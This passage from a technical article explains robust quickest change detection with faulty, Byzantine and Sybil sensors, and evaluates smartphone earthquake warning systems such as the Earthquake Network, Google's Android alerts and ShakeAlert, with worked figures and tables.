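Lee and colleagues allow a sensor's membership to depend on any information the centre already has, so the centre can remove a sensor because of its past scores. Membership must not depend on the reading the sensor is about to send. An earthquake can easily violate this condition, because people who feel shaking tend to grab their phones, which stops those phones from serving as sensors.

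Suppose an earthquake shakes 100 of the example's phones, so that 40 would send a 1 and 60 a 0. If all of them report, the evidence is 40 × 1.386 − 60 × 0.405 = +31. Now suppose the owners of 30 of the 40 pick up their phones before the report goes out. The centre receives ten 1s and sixty 0s, so the evidence is −10. Most of the phones that would have sent a 1 are missing, and the remaining reports favour no earthquake. Freezing the scores of the missing phones gives this result because it treats their departure as no evidence.

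This causes missed detections, but an event can also cause false ones. Suppose the event overloads the radio network in the next town, where nothing is shaking. If the system sends 1s first, every 1 might get through but only half the 0s. Then 18% of the reports the centre receives from that town are 1s, instead of 10%. If the centre treats unheard phones as absent, each report it receives multiplies a quiet phone's S by 1.27 on average, and the FDR limit no longer holds.

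The centre can restore the condition by fixing the list of phones before each round of reports. It can then score a listed phone's silence instead of treating the phone as absent. If 1% of phones vanish in a quiet minute and 30% in an event minute, each phone that vanishes adds ln 30 ≈ 3.4 units of evidence and each phone that stays subtracts 0.35. Adding the reports that arrive brings the evidence from the shaken phones to about +67. A power cut that silenced the phones would raise the same alarm.

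### Why an old network is slower

Because E is S divided by t, the score a sensor needs rises for as long as the network runs. With 100 sensors and an FDR target of 10%, a single changed sensor must reach S = 1,000 × t. The table assumes one report a minute and uses the simple formula for the delay.

| Age of the network when the event begins | S needed | Evidence needed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
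| One hour | 60,000 | 11.0 | 35 minutes |
| One day | 1.44 million | 14.2 | 46 minutes |
| One month | 43 million | 17.6 | 56 minutes |
| One year | 526 million | 20.1 | 65 minutes |
| Ten years | 5.3 billion | 22.4 | 72 minutes |

After a year, the same sensor takes nearly twice as long to detect the same event as it did in the first hour. The delay grows logarithmically, so detecting a lasting fault takes only some extra minutes. A twenty-minute event, however, gives one sensor 6.2 units on average, so an hour-old network will usually miss it and a year-old one almost always will.

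All sensors share the network's clock, so a phone that joined yesterday has to meet the same requirement as one that has served all year. Dividing by each phone's own time on duty would be fairer to newcomers, but it would be unsafe when membership depends on past scores. If the controller replaced low-scoring phones and kept the others, the network would fill up with phones that had scored high by chance.

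An operator could instead reset all scores and restart the clock every day. The FDR would still be at most 10% at every moment, and the delay would stay below about 46 minutes except for events in progress during a restart. False alarms would become more frequent, though, because each restart brings back the low thresholds of the first hours, and the FDR guarantee does not limit how often alarms occur.

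Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit a quantity that accounts for this, called error over patience, which is the FDR when the operator chooses to act divided by the expected monitoring time up to then. Their procedure uses the same ranking rule but doesn't divide by t, so its thresholds stay constant. If the operator allows an FDR of 10% for an expected week of monitoring, a single sensor among 100 needs 16.1 units of evidence, and detection takes about 52 minutes whatever the network's age. That is slower than SHEREF in the first week and faster after that. The ARL is at least 70 days, and the FDR limit also holds for an operator who acts on the first alarm, if the expected wait is at most a week. Their proof assumes a fixed set of sensors.

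## Sensors that are faulty or dishonest

The guarantees so far assume that every sensor works correctly and reports honestly. Real sensors garble reports and fail together, and occasionally an attacker takes control of one to cause a false alarm or a missed event. Random garbling does the least harm because, if its rate is known, the fusion centre can account for it in the likelihood ratio.

### Random errors

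Suppose one report in ten arrives flipped, a 1 as a 0 or a 0 as a 1, whatever the sensor observed. The rate of 1s in quiet times rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the rate during an event rises from 0.4 to 0.42. A 1 now has a likelihood ratio of 0.42/0.18 = 2.33 and adds 0.847 to the evidence, and a 0 subtracts 0.346. The information per report is

0.42 × 0.847 − 0.58 × 0.346 = 0.155

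which is half of the original 0.311. Most of the loss comes from quiet times. Nine out of ten quiet reports are 0s, so flipping a tenth of them nearly doubles the number of misleading 1s.

| Reports flipped | Information per report | Delay for one phone, ARL of 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.311 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 0.218 | 42 minutes |
| 10% | 0.155 | 59 minutes |
| 20% | 0.075 | 122 minutes |
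| 50% | 0 | never |

More sensors make up for the loss, so ten phones that flip a tenth of their reports detect an event as fast as five that flip none. But the centre has to use scores that account for the flips. If it keeps the old scores with a threshold of 9.2, the ARL falls from about 90,000 minutes to about 700, or two false alarms a day. Volunteers who tap the wrong button make this kind of flipping error, and so do AI models that grade other models' output.

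*Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) applies the same correction to radios that vote on whether a channel is in use, when some of the radios may be compromised. The centre cannot tell which radios are compromised, so it averages over the two possibilities for each one, using only the known probability that a radio is compromised and the known rates at which a compromised radio changes a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1. A 10% chance that a phone inverts everything it sends gives the same rates for a single report, 0.18 and 0.42. The paper treats this as a non-adversarial case, in which the compromised radios do not actively work against the centre. An attacker trying to defeat the detector would have no reason to keep to a known flip rate.

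Honest sensors can also differ in quality. Li and Huang (2024), in *Syndrome-based Fusion Rules in Heterogeneous Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, let each sensor vote on whether its CUSUM is above a threshold, and weight the votes by information per report. They simulated ten sensors whose average readings rose by 0.35, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation. A vote from the weakest group counted about an eighth as much as one from the strongest. This weighting beat both equal votes and using only the strongest group, but it also makes the best sensors the most attractive targets for an attacker.

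### One fault, many reports

Suppose that once in 10,000 minutes, or about once a week, something makes every phone in a region send a 1 at the same time, whether or not there is an event. It could be a software fault or a broadcast that makes the phones buzz. The table shows the likelihood ratio for a minute in which every phone sends a 1.

| Phones, all sending a 1 | Ratio if phones were independent | Ratio allowing for the common cause |
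|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 58 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 94 |
| 10 | 1 million | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

If all twenty phones report an event, a centre that assumes the reports are independent will be almost certain that one occurred, even though the reports provide no evidence of it. In a real event, about six in ten phones stay silent, so unanimous reports point to the common cause instead.

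A centre that knew this could ignore unanimous minutes. It has no such clue if the fault imitates an event and raises the rate of 1s to 0.4. Let f₀ and f₁ now stand for the probability of a whole minute's reports, and let c be the share of quiet minutes in which the fault occurs. The likelihood ratio is then

f₁ / ((1 − c) × f₀ + c × f₁) ≤ 1/c

so a single minute can never supply more than ln(1/c) units of evidence, however many phones there are. With c at one in 10,000 the limit is 9.2 units. The calculation for a city with 200 phones credited it with 62 units in one minute of an event. And a detector that warns within a minute of every event will also warn within a minute of every such fault, so its ARL cannot be much more than a week. Raising the threshold helps only if faults are shorter than events, because the centre can then wait to see whether the signal lasts.

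On 4 December 2025, faulty sensor data caused ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, to send phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not occurred. ShakeAlert needs data from at least four seismometers, about 20 kilometres apart, to trigger an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). Five supplied false data. According to the US Geological Survey's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three of the five gave false readings because of a single communications fault between Reno and the data centres. The fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth was in a town and picked up local noise.

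The four-station rule looks very safe if stations fail independently. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment, the chance that at least four of five give one together is about 5 in a trillion. If three of them share a link that fails one time in a thousand, the chance rises to about 2 in a million, 400,000 times as high, because only one more false reading is needed. A rule that counted the three stations as one would have had three sources instead of five and would not have issued an alert. The system's record is good. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes a count of more than 170 real alerts since 2019 and an official who called this the first completely false one.

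More sensors on the same link would not have helped, and neither would more frequent readings. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which analyses groups of monitors, likewise argues that checking more often does not replace checking in different ways. Added sensors help only if they cannot fail for the same reasons as the existing ones.

### One dishonest sensor

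Byzantine sensors, which may send anything, take their name from a 1982 puzzle in which Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. Analyses differ in what they assume such a sensor knows. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) treats a sensor that sees only its own observations as the usual case. The theorems below assume an attacker who knows far more, including when the change occurs and everything the honest sensors have observed, so their guarantees also hold against weaker attackers.

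Bayraktar and Lai showed what one such sensor does to a CUSUM that pools all N sensors' readings. It ignores the world and sends readings with a steady upward trend, strong enough to outweigh the others. In quiet times the pooled total then rises as fast as it normally would during an event, at N × I, where I is the information per reading. During an event it rises at (3N − 2) × I, which is less than three times as fast. A threshold that takes a week to reach in quiet times therefore takes more than a third of a week to reach in an event:

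delay ≥ ARL × N / (3N − 2)

With ten sensors and an ARL of 10,000 minutes, the delay is at least 3,571 minutes, or two and a half days, compared with about three minutes if all ten are honest. The delay grows in proportion to the ARL rather than to its logarithm, so the detector is too slow to be useful.

The attack needs readings without an upper limit. A phone that can send only a 1 or a 0 adds at most 1.386 a minute, and nine honest phones together subtract 2.04, so the total still falls in quiet times. False alarms become much more common, but the operator can raise the threshold to compensate. If two phones in ten are dishonest, they can add 2.77 while the eight honest phones subtract only 1.81, so the total rises even in quiet times and the detector fails. This happens once more than about one phone in seven is dishonest.

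In Bayraktar and Lai's remedy, every sensor runs its own CUSUM, and the centre issues a warning when a second sensor raises an alarm. The dishonest sensor can raise one alarm at any time, but the other must come from an honest sensor, so a false warning requires a false alarm from an honest sensor. During an event, the dishonest sensor can do no worse than stay silent, which makes the centre wait for alarms from two honest sensors. The delay is again logarithmic, at most about twice that of a single honest sensor.

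This rule, like warning at the first local alarm, needs only one message from each sensor. However, it never combines the sensors' evidence, so extra sensors hardly speed it up. Bayraktar and Lai therefore also divide the sensors into three groups, pool the readings within each, and warn when two groups have raised an alarm. With nine of the example's phones, each group of three collects 9.2 units in about ten minutes. With only two groups, the dishonest sensor could block every warning by keeping its own group silent if both had to agree, or cause a false warning if one alarm were enough. The drawback of grouping is that every sensor must send its readings to the centre.

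### Up to M dishonest sensors

Fellouris and colleagues extended this to K sensors, of which at most M are dishonest, and to events that reach only some of the honest ones. They studied three rules, all built on the sensors' own CUSUMs:

- The (M+1)th alarm: warn once M + 1 different sensors have each crossed the threshold at some time.
- Voting: warn when L sensors are above the threshold at the same moment.
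- Low-Sum: put the CUSUMs in order, discard the M largest, and warn when the rest add up to the threshold.

Top-Sum-CUSUM, which adds up the largest scores, is out of the question here, because the dishonest sensors could trigger it by themselves.

The attacker may follow any strategy, but the worst case for these rules is easy to find because raising a sensor's CUSUM can never delay the alarm. An attacker who wants a false alarm does best to keep the dishonest sensors' CUSUMs above all the honest ones, and an attacker who wants to hide an event does best to keep them at zero.

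When the attacker tries to cause a false alarm, the (M+1)th alarm is the first honest one, a vote of L requires only L − M honest votes, and Low-Sum discards the dishonest scores and adds up the honest ones. When the attacker hides an event, the (M+1)th alarm requires M + 1 honest alarms and the vote requires L honest votes. Low-Sum loses more, because the dishonest zeros are now among the smallest scores and the M scores it discards are the highest honest ones.

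All three rules need more than M honest sensors to see the event. If only M honest sensors see it, M dishonest sensors could send the same reports when there is no event. If all the honest sensors see every event, the rules work only if fewer than half of the sensors are dishonest.

When the ARL is very large, the delays are

(M+1)th alarm: ln(ARL) / information

voting: ln(ARL) / ((L − M) × information)

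Low-Sum: ln(ARL) / ((affected − M) × information)

where "affected" is the number of honest sensors that see the event. Take ten of the example's phones, of which two may be dishonest, with an ARL of 10,000 minutes. The last column gives the delay of a pooled CUSUM that somehow knows which phones are honest and which of those see the event.

| Honest phones that see the event | Third alarm | Low-Sum | Pooled CUSUM with that knowledge |
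|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

Voting matches Low-Sum if L equals the number of affected phones, but the operator has to know that number in advance. If L = 8 and the event reaches only seven honest phones, the dishonest phones stay silent and the vote waits for a false alarm from an eighth phone. L = 3 is safe but as slow as waiting for the third alarm. Low-Sum's main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to guess the number, but each phone must send its current score every minute, whereas a vote takes a single bit.

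These figures overstate Low-Sum's advantage at an ARL of only 10,000 minutes. In the worst case for false alarms, it adds up eight honest scores, including the noise in each. The bound that Fellouris and colleagues prove requires a threshold of about 24 instead of 9.2, and detection then takes roughly 15 minutes. Setting the threshold by simulation would shorten this. The third alarm needs a threshold of only about 9.2, and it takes about 20 minutes because it waits for the third-fastest of eight phones, not an average one. Low-Sum is still faster, but by much less than 30 minutes to 5.

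Fellouris and colleagues ran two simulations in which an event raised every honest sensor's average reading by one standard deviation. With three honest sensors and two dishonest ones, stopping at the third alarm was fastest at every false-alarm rate, followed by voting and then Low-Sum. With five honest sensors and one dishonest one, the order reversed, with Low-Sum fastest, then a vote of five, then alarms from two of three groups, and stopping at the second alarm slowest.

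The formulas explain the reversal. With three honest sensors and two dishonest ones, affected − M is 1, so all three rules have the same delay for very large ARLs and smaller effects decide the order. The third alarm requires each honest sensor to have crossed the threshold at some time, while a vote requires all three to be above it together, which cannot happen sooner. Low-Sum is left with the lowest honest score, so at the same threshold it warns at the same moment as the vote. But it needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms, because the three honest scores can add up to the threshold before any one of them reaches it. With five honest sensors and one dishonest one, Low-Sum collects evidence four times as fast as the second alarm, which outweighs the extra noise.

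### Why each dishonest sensor costs two

Fellouris and colleagues conjectured that no rule could have a shorter delay than Low-Sum when the ARL is very large. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019) proved this in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, using a simple attack in which each dishonest sensor reverses the two distributions. The sensors do not have to coordinate. In the example, each dishonest sensor would send 1s at a rate of 0.4 in quiet times and 0.1 during an event.

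Each of the M dishonest phones can cancel out the information from one honest phone. In quiet times, one phone of the pair sends 1s at a rate of 0.1 and the other at 0.4, and during an event they swap rates. A centre that does not know which phone is which receives the same mixture before and during the event, so the pair gives it no information. In their proof, Huang and colleagues even assume that the centre knows which honest sensors are unpaired. The best it can do is run a CUSUM on those sensors, whose number is the number of honest sensors minus M.

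Protecting against M dishonest sensors among K therefore leaves K − 2M sensors' worth of evidence. If all the honest phones see the event, the delay for ten phones rises from 3.0 minutes at M = 0 to 3.7, 4.9, 7.4 and 15 minutes at M = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Detection is impossible at M = 5. Huang and colleagues also note that voting reaches the limit, so one-bit reports are enough in principle.

Allowing for dishonest sensors slows detection mainly in places with few sensors. Losing four phones makes little difference in a city with 200. In a village with three phones, allowing for one dishonest phone triples the detection delay from 10 minutes to 30. If the village is one of 1,000 regions that share an allowance of one false alarm a week, the delay rises from 17 minutes to 52. No method can protect the village if two of its three phones might be dishonest.

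Another way to limit a dishonest sensor's influence is to take the median of each round's readings instead of the average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that one compromised monitor can drag an average arbitrarily far, while the median moves only a limited distance until half of the monitors are compromised. The median carries 2/π as much information as the average, so the detection delay is 57% longer. It also discards extreme readings because an attacker would forge those, but when an event reaches only a few sensors, the discarded readings include the ones that detected it.

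### Where M comes from

The theorems take M as given. Fellouris and colleagues suggest basing it on what the operator knows about the quality of each sensor, or treating it as a parameter that sets how much robustness to add. If an event is sure to reach at least Q sensors, they recommend a small M, no larger than Q, as a precaution with little downside, even where nobody suspects an attack.

Reports alone cannot determine the number. The reversed phones above look the same as their honest partners until someone independently learns whether an event occurred. An operator who learns this can check which phones were wrong, but the check catches faulty phones better than dishonest ones, because an attacker can report correctly until the day of the attack.

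Setting M too low lets an attacker cause false alarms, while setting it too high makes the system miss events. If the operator allows for two dishonest phones and there are three, the attacker can trigger a false alarm at any time. If the operator allows for five and there are none, the system misses every event that five or fewer phones detect.

M should be at least as large as the biggest group of sensors that a single flaw, or a single cable, can affect. For example, someone who finds a flaw in one version of an app controls every phone that runs it. Calculating M from a failure rate can make it too small, because the calculation usually assumes that sensors fail independently. If each of 1,000 phones had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, there would be ten compromised phones on average and more than twenty in only about one network in 700, so M = 20 would be ample. ShakeAlert's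 four-station minimum amounts to M = 3, which was enough for the three stations behind the faulty link but not for the two others that happened to misread at the same time.

### False identities

A factory operator knows how many sensors the factory has bought, but the operator of a network that anyone can join knows only how many accounts have registered, and one person can register many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named this problem and showed that a single hostile participant with enough identities can control a large share of a system, defeating the redundancy meant to protect it. No fixed M prevents this, because an attacker who faces an eleventh-alarm rule can create eleven phones in software, and if the operator raises M to 100, the attacker can create 101. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) makes the same point about majority voting, which an attacker can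 defeat by creating enough identities to outnumber the honest voters.

False phones can also hide an event. In a pooled CUSUM, each phone that claims to be on duty and reports nothing subtracts 0.405 a minute, so 77 false phones cancel the evidence from 100 real phones during an earthquake. False phones can claim to be anywhere, so an attacker with five identities can put all five in the village with three phones. A probation period does not help much, because software can easily send quiet reports for months.

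One response is to make identities expensive. If each costs the attacker $10, and nobody would spend more than $500 to cause a false alarm, then M is 50. A city with 200 honest phones can tolerate that, but a village with only a few phones cannot. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) analyses costs of this kind in networks whose members keep coming and going. The analysis relies on an estimate of how fast honest members join, and it assumes that this rate changes smoothly. That assumption may well fail just when warnings matter, because a strong earthquake could make thousands of people install the app within an hour.

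The other response is to have a trusted authority certify identities. Douceur showed that without one, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. For phones, the authority would probably be the manufacturer or the app store, which can confirm that an account belongs to a real device but not where the device is or whether someone is shaking it.

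## Earthquake warnings from smartphones

Two earthquake warning systems use ordinary phones as sensors worldwide. The Earthquake Network depends on volunteers who install an app, while Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses software that comes with most Android phones. Their operators have published error counts and accounts of several failures, so these systems provide the best field evidence on detection with noisy, unevenly spread and constantly changing sensors.

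### The Earthquake Network's rule

A phone in the Earthquake Network triggers when it senses an acceleration well above its own background noise. For any area with a radius of 30 kilometres, the server counts the phones that triggered in the last ten seconds and divides by the number of active phones there. It declares an earthquake if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Dividing the number of phones that trigger by the number active allows for phones that join and leave, but the same ratio is much weaker evidence when few phones are active. Suppose the server warned at a ratio of 20%, and each phone sent its usual 30 false signals a day. With ten active phones, two false signals within ten seconds would set off a warning, which would happen by chance about nine times a day. With 100 active phones, 20 would have to trigger within ten seconds, which would practically never happen by chance. Bossu,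 Finazzi and colleagues (2021) explain in *"Shaking in 5 seconds!" A Voluntary Smartphone-based Earthquake Early Warning System* that the network therefore varies the threshold with the number of active phones, aiming for one false alarm a year in each country.

Finazzi and Fassò set a separate alarm threshold for each city in an earlier version of the detector. It compared the number of signals in the last 30 seconds with the number expected from the active phones. They chose each threshold by studying the most extreme counts in quiet periods. For a false alarm rate of one a year, the count had to reach 7.4 times its expected value in Santiago de Chile, but only 5.2 times in Kathmandu and in Iquique, a smaller Chilean city.

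The rate at which a phone sends false signals changes during the day. The model for Santiago implies that when the number of active phones rises from 51 to 416, the total number of false signals rises only 1.8-fold. Each phone is therefore about 4.5 times as likely to send a false signal when 51 phones are active as when 416 are. Few phones are active mostly in the daytime, when people are moving around.

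### Two years of detections

Bossu and colleagues checked every detection in Chile, the United States and Italy from December 2017 to January 2020 against national earthquake catalogues and, where possible, nearby seismic instruments. Of 550 detections, 11 matched no earthquake. The last column below shows the number of false detections divided by the length of the study.

| Country | Detections | False | Share false | False per year |
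|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 458 | 9 | 2.0% | 4.2 |
| United States | 70 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Italy | 22 | 2 | 9.1% | 0.9 |

The share of detections that are false does not show whether a country met the target of one false detection a year. Italy has the highest share, but it is the country that matched the target. Chile's share is low only because it has so many earthquakes. Its false detections were four times as frequent as planned, so the threshold did not deliver the target rate there. If it had, the chance of nine or more false detections in the period observed would have been less than one in 2,000.

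Missed earthquakes are harder to count, because the network's sensitivity depends on who has the app and whose phone is charging. In Italy, where the number of users was stable at about 45,000, the network detected four of the six earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, including both of magnitude 4.9 or more. Across the three countries, it detected earthquakes 3.1 times as often at night as by day. Earthquakes are not more common at night, so the network presumably missed about two thirds of the daytime earthquakes it would have detected at night.

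Coverage changed quickly during the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California. The network missed a magnitude 6.4 earthquake because it had too few users in the state. Many people in Los Angeles then installed the app, and 36 hours later their phones detected the magnitude 7.1 mainshock. The phones were nearly 200 kilometres from the epicentre, so detection took 40 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds for the ShakeAlert seismometer network. After the mainshock, people closer to the epicentre also installed the app, and the median delay for the next 27 detected aftershocks was 8 seconds.

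### Checking that the triggers follow a wave

The ratio rule ignores the order in which phones trigger. In an earthquake, phones near the epicentre should trigger first and distant ones later, at a pace set by the speed of the seismic waves. Massoda Tchoussi and Finazzi use this to check each detection after the ratio rule has made it. They model the moment at which phone i triggers as

tᵢ = Dᵢ / v + t₀ + errorᵢ

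where Dᵢ is the distance from the earthquake's underground starting point to the phone, v is the speed of the wave and t₀ is the moment the earthquake began. The errors are independent and normally distributed. They cover the phone's delay in reacting and variations in the wave's speed.

The test then has four steps:

1. Assume that all the phones felt the fast primary wave, which travels at 7.8 kilometres a second.
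2. Find the epicentre and depth that bring the predicted times closest to the observed ones.
3. Compute the variance of the remaining errors, multiply it by n − 3 for n phones, and divide by 0.6, the variance allowed for a real earthquake. If the result exceeds the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom, the triggers do not fit the wave.
4. Repeat with the slower secondary wave, at 4.5 kilometres a second. Classify the detection as false only if the triggers fit neither wave.

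The wave test's null hypothesis is that the earthquake is real, so a type I error (wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis) is a missed earthquake. In most detectors, the null hypothesis is that nothing is happening, and a type I error is a false alarm. The reversal makes sense because the ratio rule has already found evidence of an event, and the wave test can only cancel that detection. But when there is too little data to decide, the test does not reject the earthquake, and the warning goes out.

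Massoda Tchoussi and Finazzi chose the value 0.6 by simulation, using the positions of 1,000 of the network's phones in Lima, Peru. They simulated 1,000 earthquakes at random places and depths. In each, 70% of the phones responded to the wave, with timing errors of up to about three seconds either way, and a few others triggered at random. They also simulated 1,000 false detections, in which 30% of the phones triggered at random moments within 12 seconds. The test rejected 1% of the simulated earthquakes and accepted 0.8% of the false detections. The median error in the estimated epicentre was about 18 kilometres.

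Both percentages measure the errors of the test alone, not of the whole warning system. The 1% leaves out earthquakes that the ratio rule never detected, and the 0.8% is the share of false detections that pass the test, not the share of warnings that are false.

They then applied the test to two real detections.

| | Near Genoa, 4 October 2022 | Near Acapulco, 25 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that triggered | 21 | 108 |
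| Test statistic, primary wave | 17.2 | 1,026.0 |
| Test statistic, secondary wave | 31.0 | 1,039.7 |
| Critical value | 34.8 | 141.6 |
| Verdict | Real | False |

Both verdicts were correct. In Genoa, the estimated epicentre was within a few kilometres of the true one, though the estimated depth was close to zero and the true depth was 8 kilometres. The Acapulco statistic corresponds to timing errors with a standard deviation of about 2.4 seconds, compared with about 0.8 seconds for the primary wave in Genoa. Massoda Tchoussi and Finazzi (2023), in *A statistical methodology for classifying earthquake detections and for earthquake parameter estimation*, attribute the Acapulco detection to a strong lightning bolt. Thunder travels at about 0.3 kilometres a second, so it covers only 3 kilometres in the time a secondary wave covers 45, and no choice of epicentre can make their arrival times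 match.

### Why Lima's error rates do not carry over

The simulated network had 1,000 phones. In a sparse network, a detection may involve only a handful, which gives the test little power to reject it. Suppose five phones trigger at random moments within ten seconds. The variance of their times is small enough to pass the test in about 13% of cases, and more would pass once the search for the best epicentre reduces the variance further. With four phones the figure is about 33%, and with three the test cannot run at all. So a false detection in a village is at least 16 times as likely to pass as one in the Lima simulation.

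The miss rate can change too. Massoda Tchoussi and Finazzi gave the simulated phones timing errors with a variance of 1.67, but the cut-off that misses 1% of earthquakes is based on a variance of 0.6, probably because the ratio rule stops collecting triggers as soon as it detects an earthquake and so leaves out the phones that react late. If a network's list of triggers had the full variance of 1.67, a real earthquake that triggered 21 phones would fail the test more than half the time. The value of 0.6 therefore depends on the network's density and its detection rule, and an operator would have to repeat the simulation for every region, and probably for every hour.

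The simulated earthquakes were also easier to detect than real ones. In the earthquakes that Finazzi and Fassò studied in 2015, an average of 31% of active phones sent a signal, compared with 70% in the simulation. Some phones lie on soft surfaces, and others have no internet connection when the shaking starts.

### Alerts that shake the phones

Finazzi and Fassò's detector also produced two false alarms, one in Santiago and one in Iquique. They think the app's users probably caused both. When the app sent notifications of earthquakes that official seismic networks had detected elsewhere, many users received them within a short time and picked up their phones, and the server classified the movement as an earthquake.

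The false alarm in Iquique involved 12 of 140 active phones. Three weeks earlier, a real magnitude 5.3 earthquake had produced 12 signals from 119 phones in the same city, so a detector using only these counts could hardly distinguish the two events.

The wave test would not reliably catch this kind of false alarm either. A notification reaches phones across a city at almost the same time, and so do the waves from a very deep earthquake directly below. If the earthquake starts 100 kilometres down, the primary wave reaches a phone 30 kilometres from the epicentre only about 0.6 seconds after it reaches one directly above. The 2023 version of the test considers depths of up to 500 kilometres, so if 108 phones move within a second or so of one another, a deep earthquake is the best fit and the test accepts the event as real. The test does work well against causes that spread at the wrong speed,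 such as thunder.

The system's own warning could disturb phones and cause them to set off another warning, creating a loop. The Earthquake Network releases a new detection only if it is at least 300 kilometres and 120 seconds from the previous one. Bossu and colleagues say this is to avoid several alerts for one large earthquake, but the pause should also help to break the loop.

### Google's Android system

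Google's system needs no volunteers. A phone that is plugged in and stationary reports that it is online. When it senses sudden shaking, it sends acceleration data and an approximate location to Google's servers, which look for an earthquake that could explain the signals from many phones at once. If they find one with enough confidence, they estimate its position and magnitude.

The system sends alerts if the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5. "Be Aware" alerts go to areas where the system predicts weak shaking, and look like ordinary notifications. "Take Action" alerts go to areas where it predicts moderate or stronger shaking. They fill the screen, make a loud sound and override the phone's do-not-disturb setting.

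Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, report an average of 312 detections a month over three years. The system sent 18 million alerts a month for about 60 earthquakes, across 98 countries. Of alert recipients who answered a survey, 85% had felt shaking. The alert came before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and afterwards for 23%.

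Google's system had sent alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, of which only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. The Earthquake Network had both kinds of false alarm too, though Google's system has vastly more phones and a more detailed model of what earthquakes look like. Google's rate of about one false alert in 430 is much lower than the Earthquake Network's 2%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2% counts all detections, including many of earthquakes too small for Google to send an alert.

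A more serious false alarm followed in 2025, when Google's system warned people in Brazil of an earthquake that had not happened. The company switched off its alerts across the country while it investigated. Bonggolto, in *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*, called it the first major false alarm since the system's launch. Google had not given the cause when the article was published. During the shutdown, Google would not have warned people in Brazil of a real earthquake.

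### Türkiye, February 2023

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria and killed almost 60,000 people. Google's system detected it but badly underestimated its magnitude, putting it between 4.5 and 4.9 according to Android Authority. At the time, Google said that it had detected both of the day's major earthquakes and that users might not have noticed an alert in the middle of the night. In the 2025 *Science* paper, Google acknowledged "limitations to the detection algorithms".

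The Earthquake Network had only 53 phones monitoring within 100 kilometres of the epicentre. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024), in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, report that 20 of them were enough to detect the earthquake 12.1 seconds after it began. The alert went out 0.7 seconds later. It warned 382 users within 141 kilometres to expect strong shaking, and some of them had up to 58 seconds before the shaking became dangerous.

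The Earthquake Network's formula predicts the strength of shaking from the estimated magnitude and the distance, and its result depends heavily on the magnitude. The 141-kilometre radius for strong shaking corresponds to a magnitude of about 7.1. For a magnitude of 4.9, the radius would have been only about 7 kilometres. Both systems detected the earthquake, so neither missed it in the classical sense, but for most people in danger Google's underestimate of the magnitude was as bad as a miss.

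Even an estimate of 7.1 was too low. Antakya, where the shaking was among the most violent, is about 160 kilometres from the network's estimated epicentre. Users there had about a minute to act, but the alert warned them of moderate shaking. The magnitude of a large earthquake is hard to estimate because the earthquake is still growing when the alert goes out. This one ruptured 350 kilometres of fault over about 80 seconds. Google has since revised its algorithm, and according to experts' comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*, the new version can reach an estimate of 7.4 in 24 seconds. By then the secondary wave has travelled about 108 kilometres, so anyone closer would still have to rely on the earlier, lower estimates.

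After the first earthquake, the number of Earthquake Network users in Türkiye rose from 33,000 to 225,000 within a few hours. The servers could not process reports from so many phones, and the network missed the magnitude 7.5 earthquake nine hours after the first, even though more sensors should have made detection easier. The operators fixed the problem within two days by adding servers.

### The Sea of Marmara, April 2025

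The most detailed evaluation of Google's system covers a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake after 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. Google's first public account, *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), gave 8.0 seconds to the first alert and 11 million alerts, and neither source explains why the figures differ.

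Mousavi and colleagues report 90% true positives and 99% precision for "Be Aware" alerts, which warn of weak shaking. They divided the region into cells about 20 kilometres across and compared the time of the alert with the arrival of the secondary wave at the centre of each cell. They then weighted the cells by population, including people without an Android phone. Their results for "Take Action" alerts were very different.

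| | "Be Aware" | "Take Action" |
|---|---|---|
| People who experienced that level of shaking | About 40 million | About 8 million |
| In an area that received the alert in time | 90% | Almost none |
| In an area that received no alert of this kind | 9% | 99% |

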